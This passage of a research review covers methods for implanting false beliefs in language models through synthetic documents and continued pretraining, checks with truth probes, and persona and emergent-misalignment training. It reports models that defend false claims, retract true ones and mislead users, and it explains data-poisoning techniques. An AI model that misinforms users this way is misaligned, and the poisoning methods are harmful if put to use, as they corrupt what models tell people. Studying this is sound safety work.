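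A document-trained model might still have learned only to pretend. To test this, the researchers told the original model to pretend that each claim was true. It kept up the pretence well on direct questions but poorly once told to scrutinise its reasoning. They then put both models in situations where a false answer would cause real harm. For subtle claims and events before the cutoff, the pretending model used the falsehood much less than the document-trained one. The earlier test with bleach found no such gap, so this is better evidence that document training can do more than teach a model to pretend. This evidence does not extend to the egregious claims.

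Longer reasoning did little to weaken the implanted beliefs. The researchers implanted six claims, including the one about cakes, in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before answering. They varied the length of its reasoning in four ways, from asking for up to 30 steps to forcing an exact number of tokens, and always told it to think critically. None of these consistently lowered belief. In one example, the model noted that 350°F is common advice and still settled on 450°F. It switched between the true and false claims during its reasoning in at most 10% of cases, and some of those switches were towards the false claim. Beyond about 1,200 tokens the model only repeated itself, so the result is weak evidence about models that can reason usefully for much longer. Slocum and colleagues suggest that training for reasoning has not rewarded models for questioning their own beliefs, and that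 future training might.

### Standard and adversarial probes

The standard truth probe read layer 35 of the 70-billion-parameter model. The researchers trained the probe on 200 multiple-choice answers about which category a person, company or other entity belongs to. A claim counted as implanted only if the probe rated the false answer true and the correct answer false.

Document training passed this test for most claims outside the egregious grade, so it had lowered the score of the truth as well as raising that of the falsehood. Prompting passed too, even though prompted models gave up their claims easily. That result does not fit well with a single scale of depth, or with the way Sturgeon and colleagues place prompts at its shallow end. When the prompt also contained the warning about false training, the probe's ratings fell more for prompted claims than for document-trained ones. The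 ratings also depended on the format of the question. When the claims appeared as chat answers instead of multiple-choice ones, the probe rated many of the falsehoods as true even in the original model.

A standard probe tests only whether an implanted claim looks more like a typical truth than a typical falsehood. A claim could pass and still differ from real knowledge in some other way. Slocum and colleagues looked for such a difference with adversarial probes, using the smaller Llama 3.1 8B to save computation. They implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in a single model and added 20 subjects they had not implanted. They then trained a probe on 59 of the 60 subjects to separate true statements from false, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each subject.

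Leaving a subject out ensures that the probe can't succeed by memorising the topic. Without the implanted true facts, the probe could learn to treat anything recently acquired from synthetic documents as false. To detect a falsehood it has not seen, the probe needs something that implanted and ordinary falsehoods share and that true facts, implanted or not, lack.

The probe detected most of the implanted falsehoods. Among those implanted with documents, it missed all the events dated after the knowledge cutoff and three of the five dated before the cutoff.

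In a public summary of the work, Slocum and colleagues treat such a probe's success as a sign that the model still encodes which claims are false. They are more cautious in the paper, with good reason. They examined an adversarial probe with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into many features, each of which tends to respond to a recognisable kind of text. Some of the features the probe relied on responded to false statements, such as conspiracy theories and wrong geography. Others responded to hypothetical questions, such as how much helium would lift an elephant, or to whether something was normal or unusual.

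The last kind of feature may come from the training documents, which use words of surprise far more often than ordinary web text. When asked whether it had any surprising beliefs, a trained model often stated the implanted claim. A person who learns that bananas are berries may remember the fact as odd without doubting it, and a probe that detects oddness would still flag it. The implanted true facts remove this confusion between oddness and doubt only if their documents used words of surprise equally often. When the researchers left the true facts out of the probe's training, the probe caught more of the events dated before the cutoff, which shows that some trace of synthetic origin is also present.

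If the probe fails to detect an implanted claim, that does not prove the model believes it either. When the claim is about an event after the cutoff, the model never had any information that could mark it as false. The three claims about earlier events are stronger evidence, because the training had to overcome what the model already knew. But there are only three of them, and a model with 8 billion weights may have known little about those events.

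Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, used a Jacobian lens instead of a truth probe. The lens translates the activations at a middle layer into the words they would favour at the output. They measured how strongly words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken" came up while Qwen3-8B was answering. In models trained on documents about one claim, that claim brought up few such words and falsehoods outside the training brought up more, so the effect was specific to the implanted claim. However, the lens was fitted on the original model, so like a frozen probe it could miss doubts that the trained model encodes in a new way.

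### Plausibility, documents and model size

Slocum and colleagues measured how plausible each of the 24 claims was to the original model by giving it multiple-choice questions and recording the probability it assigned to the false option. This probability accounted for about 60% of the variation in most measures of belief after document training. The model's own ratings of each claim's plausibility, on a scale from 1 to 10, predicted belief much less well.

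The researchers kept the total at 40,000 documents and changed the number of different prompts used to generate them. At the lowest setting, all the documents were paraphrases of a single description. Variety made little difference to how the model answered direct questions, but a large difference to whether it used the claim in other contexts. Repetition was apparently enough to make a model state a claim, but variety was needed to make the claim part of its wider reasoning. A developer who tested only with direct questions would not notice the difference.

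Belief rose when the documents stated the claim clearly and agreed with one another. Making the documents more realistic or attributing the claim to respected institutions had little effect. Before training, Llama rated many of the documents as highly synthetic, yet training on them still changed its beliefs. However, wording that presents the claim as a pretence can prevent belief from forming.

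Belief usually emerged after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or roughly one to five million tokens. Additional documents increased belief most for egregious claims. Repeating a smaller set many times worked about as well as using a large one for plausible claims, but not for egregious ones. For the egregious claim that most code reviewers skip any section marked "ignore below", replacing 40,000 different documents with 2,000 repeated ones lowered belief from 80% to 50% on open questions.

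The change to the weights can be very small. With adapters of rank 1 instead of 64, one pass through the documents produced much weaker belief, but ten passes restored strong belief. A rank-1 correction to an 8,000-by-8,000 weight matrix has only 16,000 adjustable numbers. The size of a weight change is therefore a poor guide to how broadly the model applies a belief.

Larger models were no harder to change. The researchers tested six claims on models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families with between 1 and 72 billion weights. Belief stayed level or rose with size, possibly because larger models learn more from the same amount of fine-tuning data. Belief was also strongest in the largest model of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family, which the researchers trained on synthetic conversations because OpenAI offered no way to train on plain documents. Telling models about the method made no difference either,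 even when the researchers first trained them on 40,000 paraphrases of an article describing it.

Sutradhar and Roger extended the idea of variety from documents to claims. They trained a model on documents about thousands of false facts, each preceded by a tag containing its fact, then put a new false fact in the tag and used the model as a normal assistant. They counted an answer as showing belief only if it acted on the fact without citing the tag as the source. On simple questions, the share of such answers rose from 9% in the original model to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000. On causal questions and rough estimates, the model scored nearly as high as models trained only on the fact being tested, except for events after the cutoff. It abandoned the fact more easily than those models did when a user pushed back. Further training that rewarded the model for not mentioning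 the tag raised many of the scores, but those gains are weak evidence of deeper belief because the training rewarded almost exactly what the tests measure.

### Spread to other beliefs

A model could use a claim in a bakery's budget without having revised its other beliefs about baking, if it brings in the claim only when a question calls for it. A smaller experiment on Llama models with 3 and 8 billion weights tested related beliefs directly. It used document training to implant three claims, then probed 20 statements that each claim should make more likely. For example, if astronomers had discovered a new dwarf planet in 2024, it would be more likely that schools had updated their science curricula. The table gives the change in the probability that the probe assigned to each claim, and the average change for the related statements.

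| Implanted claim | 3B, claim | 3B, related statements | 8B, claim | 8B, related statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False baking instructions | +0.53 | +0.27 | +0.38 | −0.02 |
| New dwarf planet | +0.05 | +0.05 | +0.09 | −0.06 |
| Results of arithmetic vary by place | +0.21 | +0.10 | +0.54 | +0.16 |

The original models already rated the dwarf planet claim as very likely, at 0.94 and 0.85, which left little room for its rating to rise. In the smaller model, all three claims spread to related statements. In the larger one, only the arithmetic claim clearly did, though the baking claim's own rating rose sharply. This seems to conflict with the 70-billion-weight model's wide use of implanted claims in its reasoning. Perhaps the larger models work out a claim's consequences when a task needs them, without storing each one as a revised belief. The two studies used different models and measures,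 so this explanation remains a guess.

The 3-billion-weight model also changed its ratings of unrelated statements, such as whether sloths can hold their breath longer than dolphins. Training on false facts also weakened the general distinction between truth and falsehood. In the 8-billion-weight model, obviously true statements originally scored 0.88 higher on average than obviously false ones. After training on a false claim, the gap was between 0.67 and 0.78, even with a retrained probe. A sudden change of subject matter can have a similar effect, so the falsehood of the claim may not be the cause. Training on mathematical reasoning reduced the gap to 0.75, though training on neutral airline conversations left it at 0.88.

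Sutradhar and Roger found a related side effect by asking models whether various entities were real or fictional. They used 24 real entities and sets of fictional ones that included Hogwarts and an invented river. Models trained on documents about a single false fact lost much of their ability to tell real entities from fictional ones, while the model trained on many facts with tags kept most of it. Scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics barely changed in any of the models, so ordinary benchmarks would not have revealed the damage.

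The claim itself can also turn up where it doesn't belong. One of Slocum and colleagues' models had learned a false story about the approval of Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, and it brought up the drug when asked how regulators evaluate treatments for rare diseases. The tag and the web pages greatly reduced this but didn't eliminate it.

### False facts in continued pretraining

Developers often update a model by continuing its pretraining on newer text, some of which will be wrong. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025), in *Layer of Truth*, studied how much false text it takes to change an answer. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights on texts about 52 well-known facts, in styles ranging from news to forum posts. Some of the texts gave the correct answer, and the rest gave a plausible wrong one, such as Marseille as the capital of France. For a question *x*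 with correct answer *y*<sup>+</sup> and wrong answer *y*<sup>−</sup>, they defined the model's preference as

ΔLL = log *p*(*y*<sup>+</sup> | *x*) − log *p*(*y*<sup>−</sup> | *x*)

which is positive when the model finds the correct answer more probable. They also classified the answers that the model actually wrote.

| Share of training texts that were false | Answers that gave the false version |
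|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% or 100% | more than 55%, up to about 64% |

The share of answers that matched neither version stayed at roughly 25% to 35% throughout, so the models mostly swapped correct answers for false ones and did not simply become less certain. Preferences often held steady for a long stretch of training and then flipped abruptly. When the texts were entirely false, a visible shift appeared after about 1,000 training steps.

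The conference abstract of *Layer of Truth* describes flips as needing only minimal exposure to false text. That fits the speed of change when all the texts were false better than it fits the result when 10% were false and the rest repeated the correct answer. Synthetic document fine-tuning resembles the all-false condition, because none of its documents give the correct answer.

Churina and colleagues also found that common, concrete facts shifted more than specialised ones, which seems to conflict with the finding that egregious claims are hard to implant through document training. The two results may be compatible, because all the wrong answers in *Layer of Truth* were chosen to be plausible, and preferring one short answer to another is a much easier test than recognising a falsehood in a text. Slocum and colleagues trained Llama 70B only on English documents, and its implanted beliefs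 were just as strong in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean. By contrast, the Qwen models gave the false answer less consistently in Russian than in English, and gave unclear answers more often.

Churina and colleagues asked the models to justify their false answers, to see whether those answers affected reasoning. Early in training, the models gave coherent but false explanations, such as that helium has four protons. After more than 1,000 steps, the false answers remained but the explanations broke down into loops and fragments. Churina and colleagues take this as evidence that training rewrote internal representations, but general damage to the model explains it at least as well. Scores on a common-sense test fell severely, while a comparable run without false texts caused only a small drop. Scores on a logic test rose sharply in the 7-billion-weight model, which neither explanation easily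 accounts for.

The internal measurements suggest that the change came late in the computation. Churina and colleagues applied the model's final decoding step to each layer of the 3-billion-weight model to see which answer that layer favoured. When at least half the texts were false, the preference for the wrong answer was concentrated in roughly the last 12 of the 36 layers. Replacing activations there with those of the original model restored the correct preference in up to 56.8% of cases. This is consistent with the model still representing the truth in its middle layers but no longer using it to answer. However, activations so close to the output already contain much of the answer, so replacing them partly amounts to copying in the original model's answer.

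## Played roles and emergent misalignment compared

In the experiments on implanted facts, the training texts stated each false claim outright. Sturgeon and colleagues studied less direct training. They taught models to talk like Charles Darwin or to give bad medical advice, then tested what the models represented as true about subjects the training was not meant to teach, such as the physics of light or the history of the Holocaust.

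Sturgeon and colleagues compared five interventions on Llama 3.3 70B and repeated much of the work on Qwen models. Four give the model a historical persona: a system prompt, examples in the context, supervised fine-tuning on in-character answers, and character training. The fifth is fine-tuning on harmful advice, which produces emergent misalignment. On the spectrum they propose, character training falls between role-play at the shallow end and emergent misalignment at the deep end. Their behavioural results show a large difference between ordinary role-play and the other two, but the case for a single spectrum is weaker.

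### Fifteen historical personas

To test whether a model has taken on a character's beliefs, an experimenter has to know what those beliefs are. That is hard for an invented character such as Voldemort. The errors of past centuries are better documented, and the model already knows the modern view. Sturgeon and colleagues therefore used ten real people, from Herodotus to Richard Nixon, and five generic figures such as an Athenian chronicler and a 1930s radio engineer. For each persona, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 120 statements of each of four kinds. These are examples for Darwin in 1882:

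| | Darwin would accept it | Darwin would reject it |
|---|---|---|
| False today | Light travels through the luminiferous aether | The Sun orbits the Earth |
| True today | Species evolve by natural selection | The continents drift |

The main comparison is between falsehoods the persona believes and falsehoods it rejects, which cover the same topics. Both kinds had nearly the same probe score in the original model. If taking on the persona changes what the model represents as true, the scores for the believed falsehoods should rise relative to those for the rejected ones.

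A probe would also show no change if the model had failed to adopt the role. To check, the researchers asked each persona 25 questions and had Claude Opus 4.6 judge whether the answers came from the character and how well they fitted the character's worldview, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Method (Llama 3.3 70B) | Answers in character | Worldview score |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 100% | 59 |
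| Persona fine-tuning | 98% | 87 |
| 32 examples in the context | 50% | 30 |

Qwen 3 8B adopted the roles about as fully under prompting as under fine-tuning. The in-context average combines famous characters, which the model adopted 80% to 100% of the time, with obscure ones, which it never adopted. Weak in-context results may therefore reflect a failure to adopt the role, but this cannot explain weak results from prompting or fine-tuning. The in-context method comes from *In context learning alone can induce weird generalisation* (Berczi, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which describes the resulting personas as largely role-play.

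### Probe scores and behaviour

The misaligned models were trained on about 7,000 examples of bad medical advice. Sturgeon and colleagues scored them on 13 sets of 200 paired statements. In each pair, one statement was aligned or correct and the other was its opposite. Some sets covered atrocities, conspiracy theories, crime or betrayal, and others covered neutral facts such as the capital of France.

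The behavioural tests adapt the belief-depth tests by Slocum and colleagues. After the model asserts a false claim, the user either challenges it ("Are you sure? Many experts disagree") or asks a question whose answer depends on the claim. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then classifies the reply. The defend rate is the share of challenges after which the model stands by the claim, and consistent reasoning is the share of follow-up answers that fit the claim.

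| Intervention (Llama 3.3 70B) | Change on the truth probe | Defend rate | Consistent reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona fine-tuning | Lift of +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Character training | Gap of +0.124 (layer 30) | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | Lift of +0.28 (layer 56) | 56% | 82% |

Before the harmful training, the models defended at most 3% of the false statements in any category and reasoned consistently from at most 13%.

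The fine-tuned personas sounded right but gave up their claims easily. In one exchange, the Darwin persona asserted that the aether carries light, then withdrew the claim when challenged, saying, still in character, that he was no physicist. The training prompt had described Darwin as modest and willing to admit uncertainty, so some of this may be good acting. But modesty can't be the whole explanation, because the fine-tuned personas defended 65% of the truths their era accepted and only 0.5% of the falsehoods it rejected.

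Whether character training or emergent misalignment goes deeper depends on the test. Character training produced a higher defend rate, but less consistent reasoning and a smaller change on the probe.

The probe figures in the table also measure different things. The +0.28 is a lift, meaning the change in the score of one group of false statements. The +0.124 is the difference between the changes in two groups, measured at another layer. At layer 56, that difference was +0.20 for character training. The nearest equivalent for emergent misalignment is +0.27, the lift on statements about atrocities minus the lift on neutral facts. These two figures are much closer to each other than 0.124 and 0.28 are, but they aren't strictly comparable, because subtracting neutral facts is a less demanding correction than subtracting falsehoods on the same topics.

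On Qwen 3 8B, the fine-tuned personas defended 17% of their era's false beliefs and reasoned consistently from 26%. Character training raised the share defended to 42%, almost the same as the 43% for emergent misalignment. Probe scores changed less than in Llama. The gap was +0.09 for character training and +0.05 for persona fine-tuning, and emergent misalignment raised scores on the two groups of statements about atrocities by 0.16 and 0.13.

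### The protection gap

Sturgeon and colleagues call the difference between the two kinds of falsehood the protection gap. If Δ is the change in a group's average probe score, then

protection gap = Δ<sub>believed</sub> − Δ<sub>rejected</sub>

A positive gap does not mean that the model has come to represent the believed claims as true. They may only have fallen less than the others, as they did at layer 30 of Llama:

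| Change in raw probe score | System prompt | Persona fine-tuning | 32 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believed falsehoods | −0.91 | −0.07 | −0.50 |
| Rejected falsehoods | −1.88 | −1.67 | −1.38 |
| Protection gap | +0.97 | +1.60 | +0.88 |

Scores fell for every kind of statement, including plain truths, which dropped by 2.38 under the system prompt. Before the model took on any persona, both kinds of falsehood scored about −1, and the truths that the era accepted scored about +0.4. Persona fine-tuning therefore left the aether's score roughly unchanged, well inside the false region, while lowering the scores of other falsehoods further.

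The gap was positive for nearly every persona under every method, which is good evidence that the effect is selective. But the gaps don't reliably rank the methods by depth. At layer 56, the raw gap was +0.93 for persona fine-tuning, +0.86 for a system prompt, +0.56 for character training and +0.46 for in-context examples, which puts a system prompt above character training. The order changes with a retrained probe and the calibrated scale, where character training keeps a clear gap and persona fine-tuning has none.

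Some of the gap also depends little on the character. The gap on Llama was +0.88 with 32 facts about the right person in the context, +0.67 with facts from the other personas' biographies, and about +0.35 with encyclopedia-style facts on neutral topics. Most of the effect in Llama may therefore be a general tilt towards old-fashioned beliefs. Qwen 3 8B gave a positive gap only for the matching biography, but one of its neutral controls gave −2.24, so these measurements are noisy.

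A model that had adopted Darwin's worldview should also become less sure of truths Darwin would have rejected, such as continental drift. Prompting, in-context examples and persona fine-tuning did not significantly reduce this confidence, but character training did. On a retrained probe, scores for modern truths that the persona's era rejected fell by 0.15 relative to truths it accepted. The frozen probe did not confirm the fall, but the models' behaviour did. The character-trained models denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model, and the increase appeared in all 15 personas. This is the strongest evidence that character training does more than teach a manner of speaking, although the relative fall in probe scores was only 0.04 on Qwen.

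### What character training adds

The character-training method comes from *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025). Each of its constitutions consists of about ten first-person assertions, such as "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter".

In the preference stage, the target model learns from a stronger model's answers. It then writes 10,000 reflections on its own character, in forms such as an encyclopedia entry about itself, and holds 2,000 conversations with itself. Further fine-tuning on this material gives the model details of the character that are not in the constitution.

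Maiya and colleagues tested how well 11 personas persisted in three models with 4 to 8 billion weights. They told the models to drop any role-play and answer as their real selves, and trained a classifier to recognise the persona from the answer. Trained personas mostly survived, but prompted ones often reverted to the standard helpful assistant. In another test, the original model gave the first answer, and the trained model continued after the user typed "Tell me more". For Llama 3.1 8B, the classifier's F1 score (where 1 is perfect) was 0.79 after the preference stage alone and 0.95 after the full training.

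A persona can persist through such tests without any change in what the model takes to be true. Most of the personas were styles of speaking, such as sarcastic, poetic or nonchalant, and Maiya and colleagues describe the method as changing the manner of a response more than its content. One persona, a saboteur that gave subtly bad advice, lowered Llama's score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, from 46% to 34%. But its constitution had asked for misleading answers, so the model may have been following the constitution rather than acting on false beliefs. The historical personas fill this gap because their characters would believe claims that the model takes to be false.

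The amount of data doesn't seem to explain character training's higher defend rate, although it also uses far more than the 300 answers behind each fine-tuned persona. When Sturgeon and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on 7,049 answers in the character of the mathematician Ada Lovelace, the model defended only 3% of her era's false beliefs. The preference training or the self-descriptions must matter, but no experiment has yet separated their effects for historical claims.

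### Controls on the misaligned models

The Lovelace models were mainly a control for emergent misalignment. They used the same base models, training settings and number of examples as the misaligned ones. In each cell below, the first figure is for Lovelace and the second for emergent misalignment.

| Examples | Model | Probe lift | Defend rate | Consistent reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | Qwen 3 8B | +0.07 / +0.03 | 10% / 41% | 32% / 66% |
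| 4,000 | Llama 3.3 70B | −0.03 / +0.18 | 2% / 49% | 32% / 90% |
| 7,049 | Qwen 3 8B | −0.05 / +0.29 | 10% / 33% | 21% / 79% |
| 7,049 | Llama 3.3 70B | +0.17 / +0.44 | 3% / 46% | 26% / 91% |

For the one character tested, more training does not turn this sort of role-play into stubborn commitment. The probe results are less consistent. With 4,000 examples, the misaligned Qwen model defended 41% of its false claims, although their probe scores had hardly moved. The lift for Llama was +0.44, well above the +0.28 in the main results, even though the number of examples, layer and kind of statement were the same. Because the results vary this much, a difference of about 0.1 between two interventions means little.

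A dose-response test checks whether more misalignment brings more lift. In Llama, the lift on statements about atrocities was +0.21 after training on 4,000 examples of bad medical advice and +0.28 after the full 7,049. A model trained on three harmful datasets had a lift of +0.51 and gave misaligned answers 38% of the time, compared with 6% for the model trained on the full medical set. However, part of the rise in the most heavily trained models was a shift of the whole scale, which raised neutral statements too. Sturgeon and colleagues therefore claim only that the raw lift rose, not that the part specific to atrocities rose steadily.

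Bad medical advice contains false claims about the world, so a shift on the truth probe might come from learning to assert falsehoods. Sturgeon and colleagues also trained Qwen 2.5 14B on insecure code, which contains no such claims. The resulting model was weakly misaligned, with 1.3% misaligned answers against 12.6% for the medical version. Its probe scores for denials of historical atrocities still rose by 0.23, compared with 0.41 for the medical version. But its scores fell by 0.36 for false statements in favour of AI dominating humans and by 0.31 for those in favour of betrayal. A generally misaligned worldview ought to have raised these scores as well. The shift common to both datasets is narrower and concerns statements about historical evil.

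### Rotation of the truth direction

As a last control, Sturgeon and colleagues compared the probe's truth direction before and after each kind of training. In Llama, the cosine similarity was about 0.97 for persona fine-tuning and 0.58 for emergent misalignment. In the two Qwen models, it was 0.49 and 0.35 for emergent misalignment. They take this as a hint that role-play directs the model to a character it already contains, while emergent misalignment reorganises how it represents truth.

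The comparison is limited evidence because the 0.97 comes from layer 30 and the 0.58 from layer 56. At layer 56, the average cosine for the historical personas was 0.82 for persona fine-tuning and 0.40 for character training. Character training therefore rotated the direction more than emergent misalignment did, although it is shallower on the proposed spectrum. The ordinary cosine is also a crude measure, as Ying and colleagues found.

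*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports contrary evidence from a version of Llama 3.3 70B made misaligned by training on risky financial advice. The training lowered the model's score on the honesty benchmark MASK from 56% to 46%. Adding an honesty vector taken from the original model raised the score to between 75% and 79%, depending on the steering method. This shows that much of the original structure remains usable, but it is too weak to establish the paper's conclusion that emergent misalignment leaves the honesty direction unrotated. A vector can still push a model the right way when the direction has turned by a moderate angle, and honesty in answering is not the same as the truth of a statement.

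Rotation might also have created the lift artificially, because each misaligned model had its own retrained probe. Sturgeon and colleagues checked this by scoring the misaligned models with the original probe and the original reference means. The lift for atrocity denials rose from +0.29 to +0.48 in Llama, and it also rose in both Qwen models, so the activations moved along the original truth direction. The size of the lift on this fixed scale is harder to trust, because the original means do not cancel out a shift shared by all statements.

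### What the lift and the defend rate have in common

If a change in represented truth caused the misaligned models' stubbornness, they should be most stubborn about the claims whose scores rose most. The lift varied a great deal between subjects:

| Kind of false statement | Qwen 2.5 14B | Qwen 3 8B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of historical atrocities | +0.41 | +0.16 | +0.29 |
| Praise for people who committed them | +0.25 | +0.13 | +0.27 |
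| Conspiracy theories | +0.18 | +0.02 | +0.16 |
| Innate inferiority of some groups | +0.25 | +0.05 | +0.13 |
| Approval of betrayal | +0.07 | −0.07 | +0.13 |
| AI dominance over humans | +0.03 | −0.10 | +0.12 |
| Approval of crime | +0.21 | +0.07 | +0.07 |
| Approval of violence | +0.16 | +0.09 | +0.03 |
| Everyday facts | +0.08 | −0.02 | +0.01 |

The headline lift of +0.28 for Llama averages only the top two rows, and the average across all 13 categories is about +0.11. The 56% defend rate and the 82% rate of consistent reasoning, however, cover every category, and both were high throughout. The misaligned models defended false statements about everyday facts, such as K2 being the tallest mountain, even though the probe still clearly classified such statements as false.

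Lift and defend rate correlated at about 0.47 across the categories, which with 13 data points could easily be chance. Lift and consistent reasoning did not correlate. Sturgeon and colleagues accept in their appendix that the behavioural test measures general rigidity and is not specific to misaligned claims.

They also have evidence against the simplest version of that explanation, that the model never backs down. They presented ordinary true statements as the model's own and challenged those too. The misaligned Llama defended 35% of the truths and 56% of the falsehoods, and the misaligned Qwen 3 8B defended 21% and 43%. The original models defended truths more often than falsehoods.

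Together with the results for the neutral categories, this result points to a tendency to stand by false claims of any kind and retract true ones. A disposition to mislead would predict this even for claims about mountains and capitals, whereas a change in what the model represents as true would not. Standing by a false claim and retracting a true one both leave the user misinformed, and training on bad medical advice teaches the model to misinform. A model could behave this way while representing every claim correctly. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) goes further and argues that training a model against its own beliefs can itself induce misalignment.

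Sturgeon and colleagues reply that probes and behaviour agree when compared one statement at a time. For 1,800 believed falsehoods, they compared the probe score with whether the persona defended the statement when challenged. The fine-tuned personas defended about 7% of the statements that scored one standard deviation below the average and 27% of those one standard deviation above it. The correlation within each persona averaged 0.21 and was positive for 14 of the 15. Part of this correlation could arise because some errors are more plausible than others, but a correlation of 0.15 remained when they used the change in a statement's score instead of the score itself.

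This is evidence that the probe picks up something relevant to behaviour, but it is weak. A correlation of 0.21 accounts for about 4% of the variation, and the scores come from layer 30, where the probe had failed its check on chat-formatted text. More importantly, the correlation is for persona fine-tuning, the intervention that changed the model least. For emergent misalignment, the same within-category analysis gave a correlation of −0.05. Sturgeon and colleagues suggest that lift varies too little within a category to reveal a relationship. That may be right, but the two kinds of evidence still have not been shown to agree for emergent misalignment, where agreement matters most.

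### Moral judgements and unmatched statements

Many of the statements used on the misaligned models are moral judgments rather than factual claims. The instructions for writing them defined the "true" member of each pair as the factually correct or morally aligned one. The statements counted as false include "Torture is a legitimate and effective method for extracting critical intelligence" and the view that giving to charity wastes money. A model that came to approve of torture would have changed its values, but a probe can't settle the philosophical question of whether it would also have changed what it takes to be true.

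A truth probe may well respond to such a change, because the factual probes that Ying and colleagues trained on the same Llama model also classified ethical sentences, such as "I told the jury the correct information", as true. A higher score for a statement praising a dictator could therefore reflect approval as much as belief.

This objection has limits, because a general loss of moral disapproval does not explain the results. The largest lift in all three models was for denials of atrocities, which are factual claims, and conspiracy theories also rose in Llama and in Qwen 2.5 14B. The most purely moral statements about violence and crime barely moved in Llama. For the factual claims, though, we cannot tell from the lift alone where a statement ends up between falsehood and truth. If the original model placed Holocaust denial below the average falsehood, a rise of 0.29 might do little more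 than bring it up to that average. Even if the statement started at the average, it would still end up nearer to falsehood than to truth.

The comparison between role-play and emergent misalignment is also weak because the two kinds of model were tested on different subjects. The personas were tested on the aether and other errors of their time, and the misaligned models on 13 categories that included atrocities. The Lovelace control had the same problem. Old scientific errors and denials of genocide differ in how plausible they sound, how much the original model's post-training dealt with them, and how a polite character would respond to a challenge. Until someone scores both kinds of model on both sets of statements, the gap between the personas' defend rate of 14% and the misaligned models' 56% reflects differences in both training and subject matter. With the same personas and statements,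 the defend rate was 14% after persona fine-tuning and 62% after character training, which suggests that training explains a large part of the gap.

### Whether emergent misalignment is a role too

Sturgeon and colleagues suggest that a model already contains Darwin as a role it can play without losing its modern knowledge, whereas emergent misalignment changes associations that the model uses everywhere. Other researchers theorize that emergent misalignment also involves a role, because models select among personas learned in pretraining and harmful examples lead them to select a malicious one.

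Training a model to adopt a persona can also produce emergent misalignment. In *Weird generalization and inductive backdoors*, Betley, Cocola and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 90 harmless facts that fit Hitler's biography, such as a liking for Wagner. The model took on Hitler's persona and became broadly misaligned. The contrast between Darwin and the misaligned model may therefore be partly due to the choice of characters.

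If emergent misalignment is a role, the role varies with the training data. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six narrow datasets and asked each model whether a description of an aligned AI or a misaligned AI fitted it better. Models trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice chose the misaligned description at least 96% of the time. Models trained on insecure code, legal advice or security advice always chose the aligned description, although they too gave harmful answers to most of the 350 test questions when the researchers took the worst of ten attempts.

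The models also differed in how often they recognised their own answers. When shown a harmful answer they had written and an alternative, the financial model picked its own 99% of the time and the insecure-code model only 14%. Training on medical advice and insecure code also raised the scores for denials of atrocities in Qwen 2.5 14B, so training can evidently shift truth-probe scores in similar ways while leading models to describe themselves in opposite ways. In a preliminary analysis of activations, Weckauff and colleagues found that the directions for harmful behaviour and self-assessment were almost perpendicular, which would allow training to change one without the other.

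*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also casts doubt on how stable the change is. A handful of aligned examples at first seemed enough to undo emergent misalignment, but most of that effect turned out to depend on the length of the responses in the training data. With lengths equalised, the models could be repeatedly misaligned and realigned. The paper finds only limited evidence for a stable internal signature, which fits poorly with the idea that training rewrites a model's worldview. It does not test truth probes on claims about history, so the lift found on those claims still needs an explanation.

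Sturgeon and colleagues describe belief as a set of layers: saying a sentence, defending it, reasoning from it, and representing it as true. If each layer were deeper than the one before, an intervention would have to change the first three before it could change the last. The misaligned models' defence of false everyday facts fits that order, because the outer layers changed and the innermost did not. Slocum and colleagues' convincing system prompts do not fit it, because they shifted the truth probe's output even though the model would still readily give up the claim.

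## Changes made without altering the weights

Prompts, examples and steering vectors change the activations that a truth probe reads without changing the model's weights. For the length of a conversation, a prompt could therefore change what the model represents as true. Researchers disagree about whether prompts do this or only change what the model says.

### Truth directions that change during a conversation

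*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, by Lampinen, Li and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), reports some of the largest changes. The researchers followed a truth direction through whole conversations, mainly in the 27-billion-weight version of Google's open model Gemma 3. They wrote yes-or-no questions, with "yes" correct as often as "no". Some were generic, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, and others were about the topic of the conversation. They added each question to the conversation twice, once answered "Yes" and once "No", and read the activations at the answer word. This let them score even answers the model would not have chosen.

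If *φ*(*q*, *a*) is the probe's score for answer *a* to question *q*, their measure is

margin = Σ<sub>*q*</sub> [*φ*(*q*, *a*<sup>+</sup>) − *φ*(*q*, *a*<sup>−</sup>)]

where *a*<sup>+</sup> is the factual answer and *a*<sup>−</sup> the other one. A negative margin means that the probe rates the non-factual answers as more true overall.

In a warm-up experiment, the prompt announced that it was "opposite day" and included two reversed answers. The margin turned negative within three exchanges. But the probe might have been detecting which answer the situation called for, which is normally the true one. So for the main experiments, the researchers added opposite-day examples to the probe's training data, labelled by what was actually true, to make the probe learn a direction that still tracked the truth under the opposite-day instruction.

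They then replayed two conversations to Gemma as though it had taken part in them. One was a published exchange about whether a language model is conscious. In the other, the model taught the user about the spiritual power of chakras and ended by describing itself as a god. The margin for generic questions stayed roughly the same in both, while the margin for questions on the topic turned negative. The model's own answers changed in a similar way:

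| Share of questions answered correctly | No conversation | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakra conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99% | 95% | 95% |
| The model's identity | 90% | 87% | 63% |
| Consciousness | 86% | 36% | – |
| Chakras | 78% | – | 0% |

The answer key for the consciousness questions depends on a disputed philosophical position. This is less of a problem for the chakra questions, and the margin reversed there too.

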